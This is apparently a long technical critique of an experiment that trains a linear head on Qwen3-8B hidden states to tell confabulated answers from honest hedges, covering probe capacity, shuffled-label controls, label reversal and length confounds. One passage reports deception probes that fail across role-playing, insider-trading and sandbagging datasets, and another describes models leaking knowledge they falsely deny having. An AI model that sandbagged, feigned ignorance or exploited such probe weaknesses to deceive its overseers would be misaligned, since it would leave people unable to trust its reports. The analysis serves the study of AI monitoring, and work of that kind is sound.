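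For kalomaze's head, $d$ is 4,096. It could rank any 4,096 pairs in general position correctly, whatever their labels, and would have an even chance of ranking 8,192 correctly. By the same formula, the probability falls from about 98% at 8,000 pairs to 1% at 8,400.

Real difference vectors don't have random signs, but this makes a perfect fit easier. *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (2021) cites a more general result by Wagner and Welzl, which implies that for independent vectors from any distribution with a density, a perfect $w$ exists with at least the probability given by Wendel's formula. So if kalomaze had 64 pairs in each group and measured accuracy on the training data, a linear head could have reached 100% whatever the labels were.

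A perfect fit to the training pairs also may not determine how the head ranks a new pair. Cover, who published his version of the counting theorem in 1965, concluded that generalisation to a new point is likely to be ambiguous unless the training examples outnumber the classifier's capacity. Orhan's recursion implies that, with fewer than 4,096 training pairs in general position, different choices of $w$ can fit all the training pairs yet rank any given new pair in opposite ways. Even with 8,192 pairs, about 98% of the solvable labellings would leave a given new pair undecided.

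A trained head may still do very well on new pairs. Training finds one of the many directions that separate the training pairs perfectly, and it tends to pick up differences that many pairs share. But only a test on new pairs can show how well the head does on them.

The size of the smallest margin would say more than accuracy does. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, quote a formula from Elizabeth Gardner's theory for how many randomly labelled points a linear classifier can separate when every point must clear a margin $\kappa$:

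$$\frac{m}{d} = \left[\int_{-\infty}^{\kappa} \frac{e^{-t^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,(t-\kappa)^2\,dt\right]^{-1}.$$

At $\kappa = 0$ this gives 2 pairs per weight. At $\kappa = 1$, where every pair's score gap is at least one standard deviation of the gaps along a random direction, it gives about 0.52, or roughly 2,130 pairs for 4,096 weights. If a head separated 5,000 independent pairs by that margin, chance would be an unlikely explanation. kalomaze reports the average margin, but not the smallest margin or a random direction for comparison.

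### Prompts as the sample size

These counts assume that the pairs are separate examples. They aren't if kalomaze generated 64 completions of each kind for every prompt and paired them in every combination, because each prompt would then yield 4,096 pairs but only 128 hidden states.

The differences between a prompt's 128 completions span at most 127 dimensions, just as the differences between three points span at most a plane. Thirty-two prompts therefore use at most $32 \times 127 = 4{,}064$ dimensions, slightly fewer than the head has. If all those dimensions are independent, some $w$ gives every completion any chosen score, up to a constant shared by all completions of the same prompt. A perfect head therefore exists whichever 64 completions of each prompt are labeled "chosen". It ranks all 131,072 pairs correctly, sixteen times the number of independent pairs at which a perfect head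 has an even chance of existing. With a 33rd prompt, the total could reach 4,191 dimensions, so a perfect head is no longer guaranteed for every labeling.

kalomaze's labels are less arbitrary than that, because they depend on the prompt's group and swap for all of a prompt's pairs at once. Chung and colleagues study this kind of problem, in which a classifier must give the same label to a whole cloud of points. Their example is the activity of a set of neurons as an animal sees the same dog from different angles. If each cloud has $D$ dimensions, the number $P$ of randomly labelled clouds that a linear classifier can separate lies, for large $d$, between

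$$\frac{2d}{1+2D} \quad\text{and}\quad 2d.$$

The difference vectors for one of kalomaze's prompts form a cloud of at most 126 dimensions, 63 from the chosen completions and 63 from the rejected ones. The number of pairs affects the limit only through the shape of this cloud. The limit is about 32 prompts if the completions to a prompt vary widely in every direction. It is about 8,192 if they are so alike that the cloud shrinks almost to a point, because thousands of pairs then constrain the head no more than a single pair would.

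Also, pairs with the same prompt aren't independent. If the head handles one question well, it may get all 4,096 of its pairs right, but this is only one success. A perfect result on 32 unseen prompts would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with mistakes on up to about 9% of prompts, however many pairs each prompt supplied.

For the same reason, an experimenter has to hold out test data by prompt, and preferably by researcher, in case several prompts concern the same one. If the experimenter instead pools all the pairs and holds out a random tenth, each completion in a held-out pair also appears in about 58 of the training pairs, so the head has already learned to place both completions on the correct side. Nearly perfect accuracy on those held-out pairs would be little evidence of how well the head works on new researchers.

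### The shuffled-label comparison

The formulas assume that the points are in general position, which is only roughly true of hidden states. Many of the 4,096 dimensions may vary too little for training to use, which would lower the practical capacity. We can measure that capacity directly by training the same head on meaningless labels and checking how well it fits them.

The comparison with random labels goes back to *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states to find out what information they contain. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model, and asked whether high accuracy reflected what ELMo had learned or what the probe had learned in training. To test this, they made a control task by giving each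 word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and using that tag wherever the word occurred. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
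| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The linear and non-linear probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the non-linear one is far better at memorising. kalomaze's head would become that probe if it had a non-linear step between the matrix and the sum, so leaving the step out is a point in favour of the design. Still, the linear probe was 71.2% accurate on meaningless tags, and Hewitt and Liang note that linear probes have a significant capacity for memorisation.

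Selectivity can also change which result looks better. The linear probe's accuracy fell from 97.2% on ELMo's first layer to 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe used it as a shortcut for predicting the part of speech.

For kalomaze's data, the experimenter would toss a coin for each researcher, swap the chosen and rejected labels on all of that researcher's pairs on tails, and train a new head. If the new head also ranked nearly all its training pairs correctly, the original 100% on training data would carry no information. The new head's accuracy should fall to about 50% on unseen researchers, since nothing about a new name could predict the coin toss.

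*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but objects that random tags make an unnatural task, because a word like "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, while the control always gives it the same tag. The best model for such a task only memorises. This objection matters if selectivity is supposed to compare tasks of equal difficulty, but it matters less here, where the purpose is to find out how much the head can memorise. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the hidden states. This number is high for a head that needs many examples before it predicts well, even if its final accuracy is perfect.

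Researchers can also design a control to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would succeed when transplanted. Early positions in the reasoning succeeded more often than late ones, so a probe could do well using position alone. One control therefore gave all states at a position the same random label. A second shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which preserved the link between position and success but removed any other link between states and labels. The real probes beat the second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, an advantage that position could not explain.

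Shuffling labels without a particular shortcut in mind shows much less. It can rule out memorisation, but the head may still be using a real difference that nobody intended. If the chosen answers were always the long ones, a head that relied only on length would do perfectly on the real labels and poorly on shuffled ones, so its selectivity would be very high. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", which goes too far for contrastive data.

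### Every difference enters the score

If kalomaze's head does rank answers about new researchers correctly, it should have learned approximately the ideal score, which is the log density ratio $\log (p_c/p_r)$ plus a constant. For independently drawn pairs, that score minimizes the expected loss because it makes the predicted preference equal to the true probability. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) shows that if every pair of texts has some chance of being drawn, only scores that differ by a constant reach this minimum. An ordinary classifier that labels single texts as real or fake, like the discriminators kalomaze mentions, learns the same log ratio, but with a fixed constant. *Probabilistic World Modeling with Asymmetric Distance Measure* (2024) shows that this constant depends on how many negative examples there are for each positive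 one.

*Bipartite Ranking From Multiple Labels* (2025) proves that pair accuracy is also highest when items are ranked by their probability of belonging to the positive class, which is the same order as ranking them by the density ratio. Neither the loss nor pair accuracy penalizes the head for using any clue that helps separate the two sets.

If the two kinds of completion never overlap, the density ratio is infinite for every chosen completion and zero for every rejected one, and no finite score is ideal. An accuracy of 100% suggests there is almost no overlap. kalomaze's average margins are therefore unlikely to estimate a density ratio, which is a problem for kalomaze's interpretation.

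When the completions do overlap and their properties $f_1, f_2, \dots$ are independent, the log ratio splits into a sum:

$$r = \sum_k \log\frac{p_c(f_k)}{p_r(f_k)} + \text{constant}.$$

A property with the same distribution in both sets adds nothing, and every other property adds its own term. Take two such properties in answers about real researchers, length and some internal signal of knowledge. Let each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and let the chosen answers average 3 units higher in length and 1 unit higher in knowledge. For a bell curve, a gap of $\delta$ contributes $\delta$ times the property to the log ratio, so the ideal score is

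$$r = 3 \times \text{length} + 1 \times \text{knowledge} + \text{constant}.$$

The difference between two independent draws has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, a head that uses only length ranks $\Phi(3/\sqrt{2}) = 98.3\%$ of pairs correctly, one that uses only knowledge ranks $\Phi(1/\sqrt{2}) = 76.0\%$ correctly, and the ideal head, which uses both, ranks $\Phi(\sqrt{10}/\sqrt{2}) = 98.7\%$ correctly. Although knowledge alone is a decent predictor, adding it to length raises accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. On 64 pairs, the head would make about one error with or without it.

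The average score gap in this example is 10, of which length supplies 9. The trained head does read knowledge, so it would be wrong to say that it detects only a surface feature. But its accuracy on other data depends almost entirely on length:

| New pairs, scored by the same head | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|
| As in training | 98.7% |
| Knowledge gap reversed, length gap as in training | 96.3% |
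| No average difference in length | 58.8% |
| Length gap reversed | 3.7% |

In the third row, a head trained to use only knowledge would still get 76%. The hidden states contain the information, but training on the original set did little to make the head use it.

### New prompts and new datasets

An experimenter can measure accuracy on the training pairs, on unseen prompts made by the same recipe, or on a dataset made in another way. Training accuracy may reflect memorisation. High accuracy on enough unseen prompts rules that out, but the head can still use every accidental difference that the recipe creates between the two sets. In the example above, the head would also get 98.7% on new prompts. Only a dataset without the same accidental differences can show whether the head has learned the intended property.

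The AI safety organisation Apollo Research trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B to tell deceptive responses from honest ones, and reported AUROC values between 0.96 and 0.999. AUROC is the chance that a random deceptive response scores above a random honest one, which is the same as pair accuracy over all possible pairs. In a 2026 re-test, a researcher trained similar probes on five smaller models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The researcher trained each probe on one of three datasets and tested it on the other two. The datasets covered role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test.

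On held-out examples from the training dataset, the mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. Across the 30 tests on a different dataset, it was 0.468, slightly below chance, but some results were far lower. In all five models, probes trained on role-playing scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging, so they consistently ranked honest responses above deceptive ones. A probe that had learned nothing would score near 0.5. These probes had learned something that both datasets contain but that goes with deception in one and with honesty in the other, as length does in the last row of the table. Reversing the sign of the probes' scores would raise the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.84, but knowing to do that would require labelled examples from the new dataset.

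The re-test doesn't identify which features the probes detected. Format is an obvious possibility, since the role-playing data consists of free-form dialogues and the sandbagging data of multiple-choice answers. The smaller models also processed responses written by the 70B model rather than their own, and a probe might transfer better when applied to a model's own deception. The re-test doesn't show that Apollo Research's probes fail on the larger model.

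The small datasets made the results noisy even before any transfer. In an early version, the researcher checked the role-playing probe on a single held-out portion with only about 17 honest dialogues. The AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 0.97 depending on the random split, so the researcher switched to averaging over five splits.

The highest scores within a dataset were on sandbagging, where every model, including the one with a billion parameters, scored between 0.99 and 1.00. The researcher took this as a hint of shortcuts, because a signal that is as strong in the smallest model as in the largest may have little to do with understanding deception. kalomaze tested only one model, so the 100% result can't be compared across model sizes, and the post gives no pair accuracy on a second dataset.

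## Does reversing the labels for invented people rule out surface features?

Label reversal is kalomaze's main safeguard against shortcuts. Hedged answers are preferred for invented people and rejected for real ones. This excludes fewer shortcuts than kalomaze suggests, and some algebra shows exactly which ones it excludes.

### Splitting the hidden state

The dataset has four kinds of completion, so it has four mean hidden states. Let $k$ be $+1$ for a question about a real researcher and $-1$ for an invented one, and let $s$ be $+1$ for a plain answer and $-1$ for a hedge. The means are then

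$$\bar h = \mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}\,k + \mathbf{c}\,s + \mathbf{d}\,ks,$$

where each bold letter is a vector of 4,096 numbers. Four vectors can always reproduce four means, so the formula assumes nothing about Qwen3-8B. $\mathbf{a}$ is the overall mean, $\mathbf{b}$ is the effect of the type of question, and $\mathbf{c}$ is the effect of answering plainly, averaged over both groups. $\mathbf{d}$ is the interaction, the part that depends on the combination. The product $ks$ is $+1$ for plain answers about real people and for hedges about invented ones, which are the chosen completions.

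Both completions in a pair answer the same question, so $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ cancel when we subtract the rejected mean from the chosen one:

$$\text{real: } 2(\mathbf{d}+\mathbf{c}), \qquad \text{invented: } 2(\mathbf{d}-\mathbf{c}).$$

A head with weights $w$ therefore gets both groups right on average only if

$$w\cdot\mathbf{d} > |w\cdot\mathbf{c}|.$$

A head that uses only $\mathbf{c}$ has $w\cdot\mathbf{d}=0$. Its margins are $2w\cdot\mathbf{c}$ for one group and $-2w\cdot\mathbf{c}$ for the other, so it must rank one group backwards. A uniform preference, such as one for confident answers, therefore can't explain correct rankings in both groups.

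Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, used the same structure for true and false statements. Earlier classifiers had learned from affirmative statements such as "The city of Bhopal is in India" and failed on statements containing "not". Bürger and colleagues approximated the hidden state as

$$\hat h = \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean for the topic, $\tau$ is $+1$ for true statements and $-1$ for false ones, and $p$ is $+1$ for affirmative statements and $-1$ for negated ones. The direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both groups, while $t_P$ points the opposite way for negated statements. If we read "chosen" for "true" and "real" for "affirmative", $t_G$ corresponds to $\mathbf{d}$ and $t_P$ to $\mathbf{c}$.

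A classifier trained only on affirmative statements learned a mixture of the two directions, which is why it failed on negated ones. Training on both groups isolated $t_G$, which separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 in Llama 3 8B. It also worked on kinds of statement absent from training, including statements in German. This is good evidence that reversing a cue between groups can lead to a more general direction. But Bürger and colleagues showed that the direction generalizes by testing it on new topics and new kinds of statement, and kalomaze reports no such test of the head.

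### The four published means

Multiplying each vector by the head's weights turns the formula into one for scores, and kalomaze's four means determine every term:

| Term | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Grand mean | (2.08 + 0.36 + 0.50 + 1.88) / 4 | 1.205 |
| Question type | (2.08 + 0.36 − 0.50 − 1.88) / 4 | 0.015 |
| Style (plain or hedge) | (2.08 − 0.36 + 0.50 − 1.88) / 4 | 0.085 |
| Interaction | (2.08 − 0.36 − 0.50 + 1.88) / 4 | 0.775 |

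This breakdown is calculated from the published means and does not appear in kalomaze's post. The interaction contributes 1.55 to the margin in each group. Style adds 0.17 for real researchers and subtracts 0.17 for invented ones, which gives the margins of 1.72 and 1.38. The interaction accounts for nearly 99% of the variance among the four means, so kalomaze is right that a uniform preference for one style explains little of the separation.

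Style could still have a large effect on the hidden state when the style term is small, because the vector $\mathbf{c}$ could be very large and the head's weights almost perpendicular to it. The training labels push the weights towards being perpendicular to $\mathbf{c}$, so the small style term mostly confirms that training worked. We learn even less from the question-type term, because the loss never acts on it directly.

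The condition is also easier to satisfy than it looks, because a head can combine several surface features. Suppose the completions had these average counts, which are made up:

| Completion | Words | Words of doubt | Words + 27 × words of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, plain (chosen) | 150 | 1 | 177 |
| Real, hedge (rejected) | 60 | 4 | 168 |
| Invented, plain (rejected) | 150 | 2 | 204 |
| Invented, hedge (chosen) | 50 | 6 | 212 |

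Each count alone favours the chosen completion in one group and the rejected one in the other. The weighted sum favours the chosen completion in both groups because the large style effects nearly cancel, leaving the small interactions. In general, some set of weights meets the condition unless $\mathbf{d}$ is an exact multiple of $\mathbf{c}$ and no longer than $\mathbf{c}$, which is very unlikely with 4,096 numbers to combine.

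However, this applies only to averages. Gaps of 8 or 9 would be small compared with the ordinary variation between completions, so a head that relied on them would misrank many individual pairs. If the 100% accuracy held on enough new prompts, it would show a robust interaction, which the four means alone cannot.

### What the interaction could be

kalomaze's preferred reading is that the head compares what the completion claims with what Qwen3-8B can recall. These examples, all made up for illustration, show what else the head could use:

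| Question | Plain completion | Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| "What did Rosalind Franklin contribute to biology?" | "Her X-ray images of DNA helped reveal its helical structure." | "I'm not aware of a Rosalind Franklin, sorry. Her crystallography might be covered elsewhere." |
| "How did Elara Whitcombe's 1987 paper on tidal memory in diatoms derive the Whitcombe lag?" | "She fitted a decay curve to the cells' response over successive tides." | "I'm not aware of an Elara Whitcombe, and 'tidal memory' isn't a term I know. She might not be real." |

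The head may combine hedging with familiarity. A signal that the name is well known would supply $k$, and the claim of ignorance would supply $s$. This would work only if the familiarity signal persisted through the model's false claim of not knowing the person.

Some evidence suggests that a similar signal does survive. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), five models from OpenAI and Google played survey respondents who, according to the prompt, had never heard of a certain obscure product or organisation. In 96 direct questions to each of two models, the simulated respondents never claimed to know the real items. Yet they rated real items with favourable documented facts 0.32 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 7, than fabricated items with similar names. One pair was psyllium husk, a supplement, and "Psyllyer humb".

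Lee and colleagues also separated familiarity from content, using arithmetic much like that above. They measured the gap between real and fabricated items separately for favourable and unfavourable facts. The average of the two gaps estimates the part that doesn't depend on what the facts say, and half their difference estimates the part that does. For brands, the gaps were 0.505 and 0.631, so the two parts were 0.568 and only −0.063. The models seem to have preferred real brands regardless of their reputation. Lee and colleagues caution that the split identifies separate mechanisms only if symmetry and additivity are assumed, and that the fabricated names were imperfect matches. The same caution applies to the 0.775, because the subtraction is exact but doesn't identify a mechanism.

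The wording of the questions could also reveal $k$, since the two groups of questions were produced in different ways. A head could then learn to favour hedges after questions with many specific claims, like the one about Whitcombe, and plain answers after broader questions.

A test that used only the question would miss this shortcut, because both completions share the same question and would get the same score. Visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about images, has a similar problem. *Beyond Question-Based Biases* (2021) describes shortcuts that combine words in the question with objects in the image, and notes that existing evaluations covered only shortcuts in the text.

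Names are a narrower version of the same clue. Language models tend to reuse names when they invent people. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories from 20 models, including several from the Qwen family. Under the plain prompt, a model's most common name accounted for a little over a fifth of its named characters on average. Asking for less clichéd names didn't help. "Elara" and "Elias" kept recurring, and the most common names in the English stories were not the ones American parents choose most often.

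In stories written by the same model, two characters drawn at random shared a name 7.3% of the time. If a model named 32 invented researchers the same way, about 36 of the 496 possible pairs would share a name. Even a test on new researchers could then include names from the training set, so the head could do well on it by recognising typical machine-made names. But the 7.3% figure comes from fiction, and a request for a plausible physicist may produce more varied names. kalomaze also doesn't say how the invented names were chosen.

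The completions alone might also reveal the group. Denials about famous and unknown people can differ in their details, as the two hedges in the table do. The false hedge mentions crystallography, which wasn't in the question, while the honest hedge expresses doubt about a term that was. Any reader could notice these differences without access to Qwen3-8B's hidden states.

Models give away information they are supposed to lack. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) put hidden facts in the input of models playing characters who could not know them. One character, overhearing a language it did not speak, said that it couldn't understand a word and then added, "Something about the parking lot, though." Each scene had a second version with a different hidden fact, and Zhang subtracted mentions of the other version's fact to correct for guessing. In the scenes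 with an overheard foreign language, 11 open-weight models revealed the hidden content 66.7 percentage points more often than guessing would explain.

The figure was 82.7 points for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, a later model close in size to Qwen3-8B. Five of the six proprietary models rarely leaked, so leaking isn't inevitable when a model pretends. The hidden facts were also in the models' input, whereas Qwen3-8B may have relied on memory alone. If kalomaze left the Wikipedia text in the context when Qwen3-8B wrote its false denials, Zhang's experiment is a closer match.

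A false denial can leak knowledge, which complicates the contrast between knowledge and surface features. The model can mention crystallography in a false denial only because it knows something about Franklin or has read it in the context, so the text carries a trace of knowledge. But a head that detected such leaks would be relying on the text, and it might fail on a false denial that leaked nothing.

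A head that reads only completions could rank both groups correctly without recognising all four kinds, by giving false hedges a low score, honest hedges a high score and every plain answer a middling one. The published means don't fit that scheme, because scores differ between the groups for both plain answers and hedges. Real answers score 1.58 above confabulations, and honest hedges score 1.52 above false ones. The question could have shifted the scores to produce these means, since the loss doesn't constrain that shift, but the shift would have to be just the right size.

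### Why a combination is harder to learn

Label reversal does give real protection against simple readers of text. Suppose a scorer rates the question and the completion separately and adds the ratings:

$$r = f(\text{question}) + g(\text{completion}).$$

A linear scorer based on word counts rates the question and the completion separately and adds the ratings, giving $f(\text{question}) + g(\text{completion})$. Both completions in a pair answer the same question, so $f$ cancels and the difference in score is $g(\text{chosen}) - g(\text{rejected})$. If hedges about real and invented people are worded alike, and so are plain answers, no choice of $f$ and $g$ gets both groups right, because the labels are reversed between them. The question can affect which completion scores higher only if it changes how the scorer rates the completions.

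There are also many more combinations of cues than single cues. With 1,000 possible cues in the questions and 1,000 in the completions, there are a million pairs, so a scorer normally needs more data to find a useful pair than a useful single cue. This helps kalomaze's argument only if the dataset is large, because in a small one, more combinations also fit the labels by accident.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a toy example with the same structure. The training set labels "very good" and "not bad" positive, and "very bad" and "not good" negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model could learn what the words mean, but it could also memorise the four phrases. A model that memorised them would label the training set perfectly, but it would label "not very good" positive because it contains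 "very good".

Balancing the phrases too would remove this shortcut, but it would also remove everything the model could learn from. Schwartz and Stanovsky show this with the exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. kalomaze's labels follow the same pattern, since a completion is rejected when either the person is invented or the completion is a hedge, but not both. The intended signal and the shortcuts all depend on the combination of these two conditions, so further balancing of groups and styles can't remove the shortcuts and keep the signal.

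### Why a hidden state can supply it

A linear head can't multiply $k$ by $s$, so it succeeds only if Qwen3-8B has already computed something like their product, that is, if $\mathbf{d}$ is large enough to read. Transformers are well suited to computing such products because attention lets the question affect how the model processes the completion, and their layers include non-linear steps.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) shows how cheap such combinations can be. Computing whether both features are present for every pair of $m$ yes-or-no features would naively take one neuron per pair, or 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features. If few features are active at once, each neuron can instead check whether at least two features in a random subset are active. Averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both members of a pair gives a good approximation for that pair. The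 number of neurons then grows roughly as $m^{2/3}$, which is 100 for 1,000 features before constants and logarithmic factors. A linear head can build the product from these outputs. If $A$ and $B$ are 1 when $k$ and $s$ are $+1$, and 0 otherwise, then

$$ks = 4AB - 2A - 2B + 1.$$

This is a mathematical construction and doesn't show that Qwen3-8B works this way. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, provides some evidence from trained models. The experiment put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements about cities, half of which contained "not". Linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B detected almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, although the model has no obvious use for that information.

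The result may not hold everywhere. One commenter tried a similar test on product reviews with an unnamed internal model. Probes were over 90% accurate on the name and on the review's sentiment separately, but at most 75% accurate on their XOR, which is true when exactly one of the two is true. A probe can reach 75% without any interaction, because "at least one is true" agrees with "exactly one is true" in three of the four cases. kalomaze's pairs are a stricter test because the question-type term cancels, so a head without an interaction gets one group right and the other wrong, which gives 50% accuracy if the groups are equal in size.

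Another commenter suggested that such combinations are by-products. If two features share neurons or attention heads, the model computes each slightly differently when the other is present, and a probe can detect the difference. In Qwen3-8B, a hedge might leave a slightly different hidden state after a detailed question than after a broad one, even if the model never compares the hedge with its knowledge. This is the main reason to doubt that label reversal forces the head to read knowledge, because the head only has to read some interaction between features, and a transformer may contain many.

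An interaction that arises as a by-product would probably be weak compared with the difference between plain and hedged answers. It would then take many training steps to find, which might partly explain why kalomaze's head with 4,096 directly trained weights didn't converge reliably.

Balancing also doesn't make the single cues disappear. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) trained models on balanced data and found that the overlap in words between two texts was at least as easy to extract from the hidden states as before. It attributes this to such features surviving as parts of combinations that a probe can use. And because kalomaze froze Qwen3-8B, reversing the labels couldn't have removed anything from its hidden states.

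### Group sizes and the mix of questions

Label reversal cancels a style preference fully only if the two groups have equal weight in training. Suppose a share $\pi$ of the pairs concerns real researchers and the head can read only style. If it scores plain answers $m$ above hedges, its expected loss is

$$-\pi\log\sigma(m) - (1-\pi)\log\sigma(-m).$$

The loss is lowest when $\sigma(m)=\pi$, or $m=\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$. If the two groups are the same size, $m$ is zero and a style preference doesn't lower the loss. If 90% of the pairs concern real researchers, $m$ is 2.2 and the head ranks 90% of all pairs correctly without any interaction.

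kalomaze's table would expose such a head because it reports accuracy for each group separately. But a milder imbalance could still tilt a head that does read the interaction. A small majority of real researchers could produce a positive style term like the 0.085, and so could real pairs that were easier to separate. kalomaze mentions unequal groups only for the prompts in early reinforcement-learning runs and gives no group sizes for the head's training data.

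Groups of unequal size can also distort the averages. The breakdown above gives each of the four means the same weight. If we instead pooled all completions from a dataset with 90% real researchers and the same four means, plain answers would average 1.92 and hedges 0.51. This would look like a strong preference for plain answers, although the style term would still be 0.085.

What $k$ stands for depends on the mix of questions. When the people are all either very famous or nonexistent, $k$ stands for recall, familiarity and the recipe for the questions all at once. Suppose one in five questions about invented people came from the recipe for real ones. A head that had learned to combine question wording with hedging would rank the answers to those questions backwards, and its accuracy on invented people would fall to about 80%. Wording would be a less reliable cue for a head retrained on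 the new mix, but that head could still combine hedging with familiarity.

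## Can length, formatting and tone produce the separation?

If kalomaze's head uses a combination of question and completion, part of that combination must distinguish plain answers from hedges. The claim not to know the person distinguishes them, but so do several surface features, most obviously length. A model that denies knowing a physicist has little more to say, while an account of a career can fill several paragraphs. The request for brevity in kalomaze's note probably increased this difference in length.

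Formatting and tone probably differ too. Chat models often use headings, bullet points and bold type in long informative answers, but a three-sentence conversational comment doesn't need them. Plain answers tend to state claims without hedging, whether or not they are true, while answers that follow the note should include phrases of doubt. Without figures from kalomaze, we can only guess how large these differences are.

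Suppose, as a modest guess, that plain answers average 250 words with a standard deviation of 50, and hedges average 60 words with a standard deviation of 15. If both follow bell curves, the difference in length averages 190 words with a standard deviation of about 52, so the plain answer is longer in 99.99% of pairs. Someone could then tell from word count alone, almost without error, which completion followed the note.

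### How much length reveals about errors

Research on hallucination detection shows how well a word count can work when nobody has deliberately made the answers differ in length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared detectors on about 11,600 questions from NQ-Open (Google searches), TriviaQA (trivia) and SQuAD (longer and more complex questions). Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B wrote one main answer to each question, plus ten more with greater randomness. GPT-4o-mini graded the main answers as correct, incorrect or refusals, and refusals counted as hallucinations.

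One of the detectors was semantic entropy, which groups a model's sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they scatter across the groups. Another was EigenScore, which measures how consistent the sampled answers are in the model's internal representations. The length baselines used only the length of one answer, the mean length of the sampled answers or the standard deviation of their lengths. These are the AUROC values averaged over the three datasets, with five example answers in the prompt:

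| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Mean length | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Standard deviation of length | 0.751 | 0.610 |

Mean answer length matched semantic entropy at detecting wrong answers for Llama on NQ-Open, beat it for Mistral on SQuAD and did worse in the other four comparisons. Wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones. *The Illusion of Progress* suggests this is because models elaborate to keep a false answer coherent and because early errors lead to more errors.

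Of these detectors, EigenScore is the most similar to kalomaze's head, because it also uses internal representations. Its correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so length accounts for roughly 68% and 80% of its variance. A score computed from a model's internals can therefore mostly measure length.

The way researchers labelled answers had helped to hide this. Many counted an answer as a hallucination if its ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, was too low. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the threshold, whether or not they were correct. With no examples in the prompt, EigenScore's AUROC for Mistral on NQ-Open was 0.873 with ROUGE labels and 0.669 with GPT-4o-mini's labels. kalomaze's labels have a similar weakness, because they depend on whether the completion followed the note, and the note includes an instruction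 to be brief.

The request for brevity may have had little effect. The prompts in *The Illusion of Progress* also asked for concise answers, and the models often didn't give them. But a note in the model's own voice may steer it more strongly than a user's instruction, and a denial is short even without such a request.

The numbers are higher in Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, a benchmark of six models that interpret chest X-rays. Wang and Li asked each model three types of question about 856 images, which gave 15,408 outputs. Outputs with a hallucination averaged 1,297 characters and those without averaged 402. A logistic model that used only length predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.843. Adding the model's stated confidence, the type of question and the complexity of the image raised this only to 0.858. (Raw length reached just 0.782 across all outputs. A logistic model with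 one input can't change the ranking, so the 0.843 presumably comes from a subset, perhaps the outputs that stated a confidence.)

Much of length's ability to separate hallucinated answers from the rest comes from differences between types of question. Yes-or-no questions got answers of about 300 characters on average, while requests for a differential diagnosis got about 1,900. The five models that generate free text hallucinated in at least 96.5% of their diagnoses but in far fewer of their yes-or-no answers. When Wang and Li analyzed each type of question separately, length had an AUROC of 0.789 for diagnoses, 0.645 for open descriptions and 0.449 for yes-or-no answers, which is slightly worse than chance.

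Longer texts also have more opportunities for error. If every sentence had an independent 10% chance of containing a false finding, 10% of one-sentence outputs and 65% of ten-sentence outputs would contain a hallucination. Length would then predict hallucination well even though the model was equally reliable in every sentence.

kalomaze's pairs avoid the first problem, because both completions in a pair answer the same question. But in the two studies above, length varied as a by-product of how the models answered, and it still gave AUROC values of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. kalomaze's note changes the length directly, so length probably separates plain answers from hedges much better than it separates right answers from wrong ones.

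### How reward models respond to length and hedging

Reward models use differences in length, formatting and tone when doing so helps them fit their training data. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including one built on Qwen3-8B. For each of a set of school maths problems, they had a language model write an incorrect solution (184 words on average), a correct one of similar length (171 words) and a much longer version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model that responds only to correctness should score each correct version above the incorrect solution equally often.

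| Reward model | Short correct solution preferred | Long correct solution preferred | Long, after removing the length direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
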